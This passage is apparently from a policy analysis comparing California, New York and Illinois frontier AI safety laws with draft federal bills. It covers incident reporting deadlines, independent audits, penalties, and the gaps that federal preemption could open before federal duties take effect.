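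| Report incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, in any setting | Applies only to transparency reports | Applies only to transparency reports |
| Yearly independent audit (Illinois) | Licensed IVO every six months | Yearly audit, plus an IVO for very large developers |
| File disclosure statements (New York and Illinois) | None | Yearly |

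Some of the federal replacements are stronger than the state rules. Both federal texts count loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would have been much easier to classify. Both also allow fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft's penalties may be less stringent than the states', because a state might bring several claims over one day's conduct. But 100 days without a required audit could cost up to $100 million under the FRONTIER Act, compared with no more than $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

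The rule on misleading statements would become much narrower. A company that exaggerated its safety testing in an interview could break all three state laws but neither federal text. A state could still sue under its general consumer protection law, as California did against OpenAI. That suit would probably survive, but California could no longer rely on a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful.

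The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement would also leave out some companies that Illinois covers. From 2028, Illinois would require an audit of a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years. The FRONTIER Act would not require one, because the developer's spending is below $1 billion, and it could prevent Illinois from doing so.

### The 2025 executive order

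In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That December, without waiting for Congress to act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered burdensome.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To stop California from enforcing SB 53, the federal government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. A conflict with federal law is harder to show without a federal statute on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws despite the order.

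In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary program for certain frontier developers to share models with the federal government before release, for national security and cybersecurity assessment. The program could give federal experts useful early access, but because developers can decline to take part, it is a poor substitute for the state duties that the administration opposes.

### Whether to have one set of rules

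Supporters of preemption argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state and that its risks cross state lines. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the draft act as an attempt to replace a growing number of differing state laws with a single federal baseline, which proponents think would support innovation.

The patchwork argument for a federal system is fairly weak under current laws because the three state statutes are so similar. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states. The argument gets stronger as states add outside assessors. If California embedded evaluators, Illinois required an auditor and New York later added inspectors, three teams might ask for the same logs and interview the same staff, and each would need some access to confidential systems.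 Sharing one team would be cheaper and safer, and would make better use of the few qualified people.

A national system could also cover developers with little connection to California, New York or Illinois, and the federal government has classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that no state can match. These are good reasons to want a federal system, but weaker reasons to displace state laws before that system works.

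The Great American AI Act draft could preempt state laws months before its own requirements took effect. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the states would lose their power over model development that day, but CAISI would have until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until 1 March 2028 to hire an IVO. The gap in audits would be small because Illinois's audits would not have begun until January 2028. The gap in incident reporting could last almost six months, at least for models still in development. Both the federal duties and the preemption would expire on 1 March 2030. State laws could then apply again, but the agencies that enforced them might have lost their staff.

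CAISI would also have to license IVOs in time. It could issue a license only after finding an applicant's methods adequate for every category of catastrophic risk, a demanding standard when no agreed tests exist. If it licensed nobody in the first year, developers would have a duty they could not fulfill. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by starting the IVO duty no earlier than a year after the government licenses the first organization able to take on a client. But that start date could slip indefinitely, and an administration that disliked the requirement could delay it by licensing nobody.

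Congress could avoid most of this by preempting each state duty only once its federal replacement was operating. Illinois could keep its audit requirement for each developer until a licensed IVO had begun work there, and California could keep receiving incident reports until the federal channel opened. Developers would have to follow state rules for longer, which would give them a reason to want the federal system running soon.
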